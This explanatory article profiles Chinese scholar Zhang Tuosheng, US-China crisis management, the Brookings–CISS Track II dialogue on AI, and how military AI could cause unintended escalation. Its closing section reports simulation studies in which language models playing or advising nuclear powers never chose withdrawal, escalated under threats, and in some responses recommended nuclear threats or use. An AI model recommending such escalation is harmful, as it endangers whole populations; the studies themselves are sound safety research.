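# Zhang Tuosheng on US-China crisis management and the risks of military AI

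## Zhang Tuosheng's career and part in unofficial US-China talks

Zhang Tuosheng (张沱生) is a Chinese security scholar who works on crisis management between China and the United States, or how the two governments can prevent crises and keep any that occur from becoming wars. He taught and did research at People's Liberation Army (PLA) colleges, served as a military diplomat in London, and from 1992 to 2021 worked at a Beijing foundation with ties to the PLA. According to his author page on China-US Focus, he is now principal researcher at the Grandview Institution, a private think tank in Beijing. He also sits on the academic committee of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

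In 2006 Zhang and the American analyst Michael Swaine published a joint study of past crises between their countries. Since 2019, CISS has held unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Zhang's only documented connection to those talks is his committee seat.

### Career

The fullest biography is Tsinghua CISS's *ZHANG Tuosheng* (2020). After 1979 Zhang lectured at a PLA military college and was a research fellow at the Institute of Strategic Studies of the PLA's National Defense University. He received a master's degree from the Central Party School of the Chinese Communist Party in 1986. Peking University IISS's *ZHANG Tuosheng* (2018) gives the subject as modern Chinese history and dates his military teaching and research to between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. In the early 1990s he was deputy defence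 attaché at the Chinese embassy in London.

Zhang joined the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS) in 1992 and stayed for 29 years. He ran its research department, then its Center of Foreign Policy Studies, and finally chaired its academic committee. According to Peking University IISS, he was in charge of organising and coordinating the foundation's academic and policy research.

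He has also held many advisory seats, including one on the council of the Chinese Arms Control and Disarmament Association. An older biography from Tsinghua CISS adds a council seat at the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, an arm of the Foreign Ministry that hosts foreign politicians and retired diplomats. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, lists a fellowship at South Korea's Sejong Institute.

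His listed research interests are China's relations with the United States and Japan, Asia-Pacific security, crisis management and Chinese foreign policy. AI is not among them, and it does not appear in China-US Focus's summaries of ten of his commentaries from April 2023 to December 2025. Those commentaries deal mostly with US-China relations, nuclear arms, Korea and the international order.

### How close his institutions stand to the Chinese state

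CFISS is the closest of the three to the armed forces. It was founded in June 1989 and called itself independent and non-profit. The American China scholar David Shambaugh covered it, under the shorter name FISS, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), a survey of Chinese foreign-policy institutes as they stood in late 2001. He found that it had strong ties from the start to the intelligence department of the PLA General Staff. Many of the staff were serving colonels or senior colonels, though retired diplomats and civilians sat on the advisory council. It earned money from contract research for private companies, and also did research for the PLA and the Foreign Ministry. Shambaugh rated its influence on policy as marginal. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials current to August 2026, still describes CFISS as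 connected with the PLA.

Grandview, by contrast, is a for-profit company with no parent institution, according to the directory On Think Tanks. But it writes policy recommendations and special reports for the central government and does research for local governments. Ren Libo, a former Pyongyang correspondent for the state news agency Xinhua, founded it in May 2013, according to *国观智库创始人任力波:中外智库需要全面交流* (Li, 2018), an interview with him. The ten-member academic committee it set up in 2018 included a deputy director of the National Defense University's strategy institute.

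CISS belongs to Tsinghua University, which opened it in November 2018. A deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads CISS's management committee, according to CISS. Zhang sits on the separate academic committee, whose other members include well-known professors such as Wang Jisi and Yan Xuetong, and Yao Yunzhu, a senior adviser at the China Association of Military Science.

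It is unclear whether Zhang speaks for himself or for Beijing. No biography lists a current government post for him, and nothing he publishes binds the government. But Shambaugh argued that no Chinese foreign-policy think tank was truly independent, with one possible exception, which was not CFISS. He wrote that staff of such institutes met foreigners partly to gather information, and occasionally carried messages that officials could not deliver themselves. He also warned against dismissing them as propagandists. The institutes' journals published the specifics of a harsh official critique of the United States in the year before it appeared in the government's 2000 defence white paper.

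All this describes the system before Grandview and CISS existed, and it doesn't prove anything about a particular article by Zhang. It seems reasonable to assume that his words are his own, but that he knows official thinking well and has reasons to stay close to it. When he repeats government policy, outsiders cannot tell whether he believes it or feels obliged to say it. His more specific proposals are better evidence of what he thinks, although readers cannot rule out that someone in Beijing wanted to see how Americans would react to them.

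### What a Track II dialogue is

Most of the contacts described below are Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of two countries. Talks between governments are called Track I. Participants in Track II talks can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–CISS talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and may pick up some of the results or walk away. He added that serving officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of a single question.

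DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes one such meeting, held in May 2024, without naming its organisers. In an earlier exercise, the participants had played two invented countries. A faulty algorithm had caused one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot, and the participants soon agreed that nobody would believe this explanation. A former senior US official who took part thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese side that broad principles were not enough and that the talks had to cover testing in detail. The American team briefed the Pentagon before the trip and planned to do so again afterwards, and the former official hoped the Chinese participants did the same at home.

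A Track II group cannot make an agreement, though, or oblige either government to listen. One participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 without Track II work. That may be right, but the participant was anonymous and had an obvious interest in crediting that work.

Such talks also carry risks. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, since the point was to get information across. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a study of what such dialogues can safely discuss, is more cautious and lists two dangers: participants may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI systems, or reveal more about their own country's capabilities than they meant to.

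### The crisis study with Michael Swaine

Zhang's largest Track II project predates the interest in AI. CFISS and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Washington think tank where Swaine then worked, sponsored a joint project on how China and the United States had behaved in past confrontations. It produced *Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006), a book of more than 500 pages with essays by scholars, officials and people who had taken part in the events. Zhang headed the CFISS research department at the time.

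American and Chinese authors wrote separately about each case. The cases were the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the Taiwan Strait crises, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the April 2001 collision between a US EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter. Zhang wrote the Chinese chapter on the collision, and Dennis Blair and David Bonfili wrote the American one. Zhang's chapter is subtitled "Lessons for Crisis Management" in the table of contents published by the Carnegie Endowment.

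Goldstein (2008), in a review of *Managing Sino-American Crises*, called it one of the more ambitious joint projects in the social sciences since scholarly contacts resumed in the 1980s. He praised its new material on Chinese decision-making but noted that authors "seem compelled to defend their side's posture in the crisis", often by contrasting their own government's reasonableness with the other's conduct. This is a fair warning about a book on misperception, and it applies to both sides in each pair of Chinese and American accounts.

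The editors disagreed on some issues. Swaine wrote the introduction and the conclusion, which together run to roughly 130 pages, and the American edition carried a notice that Zhang and CFISS "do not necessarily endorse all of the views" in those two chapters. The Chinese edition of 2007 left both out and put parts of them into a new introductory article, whose main contents Swaine accepted without endorsing the whole. American readers learned of differences on "a small number of issues", while a footnote for Chinese readers mentioned some "comparatively large disputes", in Goldstein's translation. The book's general conclusions are therefore Swaine's, and Zhang's own view of a crisis is best found in the chapter on the aircraft collision.

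Besides the book, Swaine worked with CFISS on a project that ran crisis simulations and structured discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers for more than 15 years. He and Iain Johnston of Harvard University led the American side, and CFISS led the Chinese side. According to the Quincy Institute, where Swaine later worked, the US Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command funded the project. This suggests that the US government wanted the talks to take place, even though the participants were unofficial. The institute does not name an individual leader at CFISS, so Zhang's role in the simulations is harder to establish than his role in the book.

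### The Brookings–CISS dialogue on AI

The AI talks began in Beijing in October 2019. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes three day-long sessions in the first 15 months, all on military systems that use AI. Fu and Allen had led the delegations. Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who also chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's national legislature. John Allen is a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. Neither took part as a government official, but both could expect to be listened to in their own countries.

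According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private foundations paid for the dialogue, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which was founded by the mining executive Andrew Forrest. The teams met in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. They worked quietly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to take up the subject themselves.

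Progress was uneven. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, a Chinese account of the years 2019 to 2024, call it halting, and Ryan Hass of Brookings has spoken of meetings at which nothing seemed to move, followed by sudden advances. By early 2024 the two teams had nonetheless reached some common positions. They held that weapons using AI should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024 and the eleventh in Venice that October. By June 2026 there had been 14, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

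Official talks have been much rarer. The two governments held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, which Hass called "shambolic" because the sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, a position the Track II teams had already reached. The unofficial talks may have helped bring about this agreement, but the order of events does not show that they did. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that two years had by then passed without an official session.

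The dialogue's most tangible product is a pair of glossaries. Early on, the participants found that neither side could be sure what the other meant by basic terms. Each team compiled its own list of definitions, drawing where it could on those its government had published, so that a reader could compare the two. They did not try to negotiate common wording, which would probably have been vague. At Munich they compared the first six entries, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction".

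The American glossary, Brookings (2024), came out on 30 August 2024. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, and the Chinese team has issued three reports of its own. Some entries set numerical thresholds. The glossary defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or would immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An "existential risk" applies the same thresholds to the whole world. The glossary is unofficial, and government policy overrides it wherever the two conflict.

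Zhang's name does not appear in the published accounts of this work. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted more than 30 team members in Venice but named only four: Hass, Melanie Sisson and the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl on the American side, and the CISS deputy director Xiao Qian on the Chinese side. Because most members were not named, Zhang's absence from that list is only weak evidence that he did not take part. The five CISS project researchers who drew on the dialogue for the June 2026 report are Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Lu Chuanying, Qi Haotian and Dong Ting.

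His biographies are somewhat better evidence. The one from Tsinghua CISS says he left CFISS in 2021, so it was last revised in that year or later, when the AI talks had been running for more than a year. It lists his committee seats at several institutions but does not mention the dialogue, although CISS hosted it. Zhang may have attended a round or advised colleagues who did. The published sources establish only his membership of the academic committee of the centre that runs the Chinese side.

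## Zhang's case for crisis management and the American objections

Zhang (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, asks Beijing and Washington to agree on a definition of crisis management that covers both crisis prevention (avoiding acts that provoke a crisis) and escalation control (limiting how far each side goes once a crisis has begun). He considers both essential, but prevention more important. *How To Construct A New U.S.-China Great Power Relationship* (Zhang, 2013) used much the same definition. It described crisis management as both a contest and a joint effort, in which each side defends its interests as far as it can while both try to keep the crisis from becoming a military conflict.

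Few American officials would object to prevention as such. They disagree with Beijing about what it would oblige the United States to do.

### Six lessons from past crises

Zhang made the general case most fully in his 2016 essay on the lessons of international crisis management, which began as a talk at a NATO–Asia-Pacific dialogue that September. He argues that crisis management can keep a crisis from getting out of control and sometimes make a later settlement easier. He concedes that it cannot remove the underlying conflict of interests, and that the bargaining stays fierce throughout.

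His first lesson is that both sides need working channels and must send clear signals. In 1950, Zhang writes, China and the United States both wanted to avoid fighting each other, but they had no direct way to communicate. Beijing warned several times that it might enter the Korean War. One warning, sent through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, was that China would not stand by if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, which divided North from South Korea. Washington did not take the warnings seriously, and the two countries fought for nearly three years.

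In the mid-1960s, China and the United States still had no diplomatic relations, but they communicated better. As the United States prepared to expand the Vietnam War, China sent a message through Britain, an American ally, and took military steps to make its meaning clear. The Americans communicated through regular talks between the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. American ground troops never crossed the 17th parallel, the limit China had set, and the two countries avoided a second war.

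The comparison is a good one, though better channels were not the only difference. The Indian message got through in 1950, but American leaders discounted it. In the 1960s China backed its words with military moves and, as Zhang points out, the Americans remembered Korea. A hotline can deliver a warning faster, but the recipient may not believe it. The Quincy Institute's crisis manual still cautions American officials against dismissing early Chinese warnings as "cheap talk" when no troops have moved.

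Zhang's classic case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union communicated badly at first, and the confrontation escalated quickly. Their leaders then exchanged letters making clear that both wanted to reduce the tension, and the two countries avoided nuclear war.

The second lesson is that a government needs its own institutions for making decisions, coordinating ministries, gathering intelligence and guiding public opinion. Without them, departments act independently and send the other side confused signals. The government also needs arrangements with its rival, such as hotlines, special envoys, codes of conduct at sea and in the air, and advance notice of major military activities.

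Zhang then argues for preventing crises, because even one that governments bring under control does lasting damage to their relations, especially between great powers, and some are almost impossible to control once they start. He points to the Soviet-American and European security arrangements of the later Cold War as experience to draw on.

The fourth lesson is restraint. Zhang asks for limited aims and means, and for responses roughly proportionate to the other side's actions. Governments should avoid ultimatums, leave both sides a way out and split large disputes into smaller, manageable ones. They should bargain over interests and leave ideology aside. They should also avoid "commitment traps", in which a leader makes a threat or demand that is too damaging to withdraw. Zhang blames breaches of these principles, in whole or in part, for the escalation of crises from the Gulf and Kosovo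 to Libya and Ukraine. The list is sweeping, and he doesn't work through any of the cases.

His last two lessons stay close to Chinese government policy. Outside powers should intervene in a crisis only with UN Security Council authority, and he cites Iraq and Libya as warnings. Great powers and regional organisations can help through mediation, as the Iran nuclear agreement showed, provided they generally respect the rule against interfering in other countries' internal affairs.

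### How the diagnosis darkened

In 2016 Zhang was fairly satisfied with China's crisis arrangements with the United States. He thought they were more advanced than those China had with anyone else, and partly credited them with keeping rising friction under control.

Zhang was still hopeful in an April 2017 essay on the two militaries. Each now treated the other as its main potential opponent, but they had kept talking, and the Chinese navy had twice in a row joined RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise. He concluded that military relations had reached a stage where dialogue must never stop, because the risk would be too great. He discussed eight areas of friction, from Korea to outer space, and judged that President Trump, then less than three months in office, was more likely to return to established China policy than to break with it. He also welcomed a planned dialogue between the two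 countries' joint staffs.

That forecast turned out badly. The title of Zhang's 2020 paper calls crisis management the first task in China's security relations with both the United States and Japan. He wrote that military friction was the greatest risk, although the trade and technology disputes attracted more attention. He thought the Taiwan Strait was in its most dangerous state since the end of the Cold War, and ranked the South China Sea second. Among the many other risks he listed was an arms race in AI weapons. He also complained that the American military kept offering better crisis communication while the American government applied "near-maximum pressure", in the translation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

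The paper also weakens Zhang's earlier case for institutions. He now explained that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001 had eased fairly quickly because the two countries were then mainly pursuing engagement, and both governments put it first. This was no longer true. If those crises eased largely because of goodwill, hotlines and codes of conduct may achieve much less without it.

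Zhang acknowledged weaknesses on his own side. He said the United States was more aware of crisis management than China or Japan, which he attributed to its long confrontation with the Soviet Union, though he added that Washington often forgets crisis management when dealing with weaker states. China and Japan had a government hotline, but neither used it in their 2010 and 2012 crises over the islands that China calls Diaoyu and Japan calls Senkaku. He suggested that the two governments might never have meant it for crises.

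Incidents at sea and in the air had led to political and military crises in the past, but by December 2025 Zhang thought another might well set off direct fighting. High-level hotlines had not been effective, many dialogues had stalled or disappeared, and dangerous encounters were increasing. He still saw an opportunity after Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, and proposed a programme of repairs.

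### The collision of April 2001

The collision shows how these ideas work in practice. On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a large propeller-driven surveillance aircraft, and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided about 70 miles off China's Hainan Island. The fighter crashed, and its pilot, Wang Wei, was never found. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control and landed without clearance at a military airfield on Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

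Each government blamed the other. Beijing said the EP-3 had turned sharply into the fighter. Osborn said in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026), an oral history of the crisis, that he was flying straight and level on autopilot when Wang came in too fast, pulled up the fighter's nose to slow down and struck the EP-3's left wing. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral and naval pilot, told the Chinese that a slow aircraft could not have overtaken and rammed a much faster one. The American account of the impact is more convincing, but it has no bearing on China's other complaint, that the surveillance flights should not have been there at all.

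Both governments had tried to prevent a crisis by warning each other, but the Americans wanted safer interceptions and the Chinese wanted an end to the American flights. Dennis Blair, then the commander of American forces in the Pacific, had approved a protest a few weeks earlier about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots. The American defence attaché delivered it in Beijing, and Blair never learned whether it went beyond that first meeting. Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Beijing had protested repeatedly as the flights became more frequent and came closer, and that Washington "turned a deaf ear".

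Communication after the collision was poor. The American embassy called the foreign ministry on a Sunday morning and could not get through. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who helped run the American response, recalls that Prueher got a meeting almost 12 hours after the collision. The ministry said American officials could see the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on the third. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the military. When President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, the process virtually stopped.

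A hotline between the two presidents had existed since 1998. In a November 2020 paper for Brookings, Rush Doshi lists the collision among the crises in which the two countries rarely used such lines.

The silence seems to have come largely from confusion. Blair learned at a later seminar in Beijing that officials on Hainan had sent up five reports of the collision, all different, and Chinese participants confirmed that the leadership had not worked out what to do. This fits the Quincy Institute's finding that Chinese leaders do not respond to a crisis until they have agreed on what caused it and what position to take. American officials tend to interpret the delay as hostility.

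The two sides spent two days arguing about blame. Prueher then persuaded Colin Powell, the secretary of state, to drop the question and call the event a collision. When he doubted that the foreign ministry was passing on his views accurately, he also sent them through two acquaintances close to Jiang. The two sides settled on a letter dated 11 April (Prueher (2001), in *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*). In it, Prueher told the Chinese people and Wang's family that the Americans were "very sorry for their loss", and also said "sorry" for the landing without clearance. American officials insisted that this was not an apology. Tang had language experts study the wording, and presented the letter in China as a formal apology. Both governments could therefore claim that they had not given in, the kind of outcome Zhang's fourth lesson recommends.

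Zhang concludes that poor contact at the start let the crisis escalate and that steady contact afterwards brought it under control, helped by a relationship both sides wanted to protect. Prueher similarly credits his friendly relations with Jiang and Beijing's wish to host the 2008 Olympics and join the World Trade Organization. He expects a settlement would be harder under Xi.

Blair drew a different lesson. After a couple of months, the Americans resumed their flights with fighters close by, and he saw Chinese pilots' behavior improve immediately. If he is right, the danger fell without the United States giving up the flights China objected to. But Blair was defending his own policy, and the improvement did not last. In December 2022 a Chinese fighter again flew dangerously close to an American reconnaissance aircraft.

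### Prevention against escalation control

Zhang mainly criticizes Washington for habitually "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management". His example is US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. China, which claims the island, had clearly objected beforehand. On this view, the crisis was foreseeable, and Washington could have avoided it more easily than the two militaries could manage it.

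A precedent from 1995 helps his argument. President Clinton gave in to pressure from Congress and granted a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. The Quincy Institute's manual says that this helped motivate the Chinese military exercises that began the Taiwan Strait crisis. Zhang's 2020 paper argues more generally that each side knows the other's limits on Taiwan fairly well, and that the way to avoid a crisis is never to challenge those limits.

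Applied to Taiwan, though, this rule would require Washington to accept China's limits in exchange for safety. According to the Quincy Institute, American negotiators agree that prevention matters but do not want talks on military crises to get stuck on basic policy. Chinese negotiators have refused to improve crisis management while leaving the policies they blame untouched. Hu (2022), a maritime strategist at Peking University, describes the same deadlock from the Chinese side in *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management*. In the two militaries' regular talks on maritime safety, China wants to discuss sovereignty and national security as well as safe operations, while the Americans focus on operations. Hu writes that neither side is satisfied with the results.

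A president also does not command the Speaker of the House, so no administration can promise that visits like Pelosi's will never happen. And Beijing did choose how to respond to her visit. *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen 2023), a volume of American and other studies, records live-fire exercises around Taiwan and more flights across the middle of the strait. China also suspended talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. In June 2023 it turned down an American offer to set up a direct military line.

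American critics see a pattern in this. Doshi calls China the main obstacle to progress and argues that it uses dangerous interceptions to deter American operations near its coast. If so, Beijing has a reason to resist rules that would make those operations safer. According to the introduction to Kamphausen's volume, Beijing also suspects that "guardrails" would legitimise the operations it wants to end. In the same book, David Santoro, who runs the research institute Pacific Forum, argues that China's first aim in a crisis is to win, and that it believes it can control any escalation short of nuclear war.

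The evidence for that last claim is mixed. Santoro relies heavily on the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University Press, which urges commanders to turn a crisis to China's advantage. But two of its four methods for handling a crisis concern stopping it or setting it aside. The volume's introduction also says that Chinese scholars believe escalation is often the only way to resolve a crisis, but it cites only one article for this, and Zhang's fourth lesson recommends nearly the opposite.

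The critics have a stronger case about suspended talks, and some of their best evidence comes from Zhang. He wrote in 2013 that in a healthy relationship the two countries would no longer halt dialogue over a single dispute, and in 2017 that military dialogue must never stop. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, China postponed the second joint staff dialogue in September 2018, after Washington sanctioned the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. Zhang had welcomed that dialogue the year before. In his December 2025 article, he laments that talks have stagnated but does not mention that Beijing suspended some of them. Even if Pelosi caused the 2022 crisis, Beijing made an accident harder to handle by breaking off maritime safety meetings. By Zhang's own definition, failing to prevent a crisis is no reason to stop trying to control escalation.

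The United States has done the same, ending military exchanges after the 1989 crackdown and restricting them in a defence law for 2000. Zhang counted six halts between the end of the Cold War and 2013, but did not say which side was responsible for each. Doshi also faults Washington for inconsistency, saying it has sometimes been too eager for military contacts and at other times has cut them off.

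Slow decision-making could explain why a hotline goes unanswered for hours or even days, as in 2001, but not why China would turn down a new line when no crisis was under way. China also does not always refuse to talk. Hu notes that General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States would not suddenly go to war.

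Fuller records could settle some of this disagreement. A log of attempted calls, showing who called, how soon the other side answered and at what level, would help distinguish confusion from deliberate refusal. The dates of dangerous encounters would also help. If Zhang is right, encounters should cluster after American arms sales and official visits to Taiwan, and become rarer when Washington holds back. If China is mainly trying to deter American patrols, they should continue through politically quiet periods and rise and fall with the number of patrols.

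China's behaviour towards other countries gives the critics some support. Chinese aircraft harassed Australian and Canadian military planes in 2022, and Doshi reports that Beijing seldom uses its crisis lines with India, Japan, the Philippines or Vietnam. But China has territorial disputes with all four, so Zhang could answer that those countries too had created the risk. The orders given to Chinese pilots would be the strongest evidence. Blair believed that Wang had no direct order to fly so close in 2001 and was doing what he thought his leaders wanted.

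## Military AI and unintended escalation

Zhang's public comments on AI consist of one item in a list in his 2020 paper and a few sentences in four articles published between May 2023 and January 2025. He does not explain in any of them how AI could turn an incident into a war, but members of the Brookings–CISS dialogue have tried to. They worry mainly about unintended escalation, in which a conflict crosses a threshold that a state did not mean to cross or did not foresee crossing.

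### Zhang's statements on AI

Zhang made his fullest statement on the subject on 4 May 2023 in *New Rules for Changing Times* (Zhang, 2023), where he placed AI third among six fields of security that needed new or better international rules. He wrote that using AI without such rules, and especially turning it into weapons, adds risk to international security. He objected that an AI agreement signed that January by the United States and the European Union covered only the two of them, and he called for one that included every country. He also argued in the article that the West should no longer dominate the writing of international rules, so his appeal is partly about who writes them.

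On 22 January 2024, in *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen*, Zhang (2024) proposed that US and Chinese diplomats and defence officials discuss strategic stability, a condition in which neither nuclear power has reason to strike first. He wanted the talks to cover the "weaponization of artificial intelligence" along with cyber security, outer space, missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. He did not say which uses of AI he meant.

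Zhang's two later remarks on AI are even shorter. On 22 May 2024, in *China's Strategic Choices in a Changing World*, he listed ethical concerns about AI weapons among the problems created by fast-moving technology, and complained that governance had not kept up. On 7 January 2025, in *The Way Forward for China*, he warned of serious risks of war in outer space, "facilitated by AI".

Zhang's article of 2 December 2025 on crisis management does not mention AI. He again proposes a dialogue on strategic stability, but this time the related topics he lists are cyber security, space security and "nuclear failsafe", meaning measures against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He does not explain why AI is no longer on the list.

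### How a malfunction could become a war

The most systematic account comes from Melanie Sisson, a member of the American team. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides what she calls an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases:

- Initiation: an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way.
- Action: a military platform does something as a result.
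- Effect: the action kills people or damages infrastructure, military forces or the natural environment.
- Response: the harmed country limits the damage, engages the forces it holds responsible, or retaliates.

If the response also relies on AI, a second system may fail and start the sequence again.

Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: model errors that engineers can identify, model errors they can't identify because the model's workings are opaque or the AI itself is malicious, and natural interference, including from space, that distorts a signal. Her four kinds of government use are deliberate disruption of another system, deliberate destruction of it, and the accidental or unauthorised form of each. A government might disrupt a system by corrupting or flooding its data, for instance, or destroy it by cyber or physical attack.

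Suppose the Chinese interceptor in the April 2001 collision had been an uncrewed aircraft whose software misjudged how fast it was closing on the EP-3. The software error would be the initiation, the collision the action, and the loss of the American aircraft, perhaps with all 24 crew, the effect. Washington would have seen a Chinese aircraft ram an American one and would have had to respond before anyone could examine the software. Beijing might not have known the cause either. The Track II exercise on a faulty algorithm suggested that even an honest explanation might not have helped.

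The model shows where things can go wrong but not how often they will. Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of such a crisis. In a reply published with her article, Sun Chenghao, one of the CISS project researchers, says this is because there is too little data on how AI has failed in real military use.

Governments usually answer these worries by promising that a person will stay in charge. Sun distinguishes systems "in the loop", where a person must approve an action, from those "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in, and those "out of the loop", which run by themselves. He would require one of the first two arrangements for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. But he writes that in many systems that nominally meet this standard, the human role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight",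 with little real opportunity to intervene.

Sun names no such systems, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. It could arise when an officer has only a few seconds to approve a target and no other source of information about it, and so can do little except trust the machine.

Sun thinks some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually run without constant human control because they do not directly trigger lethal force. This seems too permissive for surveillance. A commander may take a false detection as evidence of what the enemy is doing and order an attack that every rule on human control would allow. Sun points out that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Misreading one of these could make a conventional operation look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

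In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar and another of the CISS project researchers, compares the risks at three levels of war. He thinks that AI in individual weapons and sensors has fairly limited effects, though these can spill over. He sees more danger in joint operations across a theatre, where AI combines intelligence from several services and helps commanders allocate firepower. Each side then moves faster. The fighting may exceed the control of human commanders or, in Qi's word, "seduce" them, and an isolated incident may quickly grow into a confrontation that neither side can easily contain.

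At the strategic level, Qi fears that better reconnaissance could let one side find the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Leaders might also rely on analysis that is biased, faulty or manipulated by an enemy. Qi stresses that the problem extends well beyond control over nuclear launches, because both countries are embedding AI at many points in large systems of people and machines.

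The 2001 crisis suggests why theatre operations deserve this attention. Beijing's slow response was tolerable because the forces on both sides waited. If AI had been helping theatre commanders plan and carry out countermoves within minutes, fighting could have begun before either government had a reliable account of the collision. But software that compared radar tracks and radio traffic might also have resolved the conflicting reports from Hainan sooner. The effect of AI on escalation depends largely on whether commanders use the time it saves to check the facts or to strike first.

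### Chinese expert opinion

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and the future of war, and found that many Chinese defence experts also worried about rapid, uncontrollable escalation, conventional and even nuclear. He drew on research for CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report on the technical obstacles that Chinese experts see to the military use of AI.

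"Many" is imprecise, and experts who write about obstacles may be more pessimistic than their colleagues. The review is still useful evidence that the concern exists in China's own professional literature, not only in what Chinese scholars tell Americans at Track II meetings. It does not establish that the experts are right, and they do not all agree.

In a Chinese article on strategic stability, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation in a crisis more likely. They blame the United States for letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons. They recommend that China substantially improve its own AI-enabled forces, work on global rules and cooperate with Washington. If AI has the effects they describe, Chinese systems should create the same danger, and improving them would increase it.

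In an earlier Chinese article on how AI changes war, Jia and Wang (2020) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They expected AI to make conventional forces faster, more flexible and harder to destroy, and thought this would strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers without affecting the stability that nuclear weapons provide. But they treated AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. This poorly describes the opaque systems that worry Sun and Qi, and it makes AI sound more predictable than it is.

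### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how AI behaves in a crisis, mostly using large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and choosing one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player knew this was an accident, so the opponent had to guess whether the escalation was deliberate, as a real government would.

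No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 per cent of those with one. This is worrying for anyone who expects AI to shorten the time for decisions, but it comes from a small number of games.

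Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording, then gave each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

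The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of responses. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Google's Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

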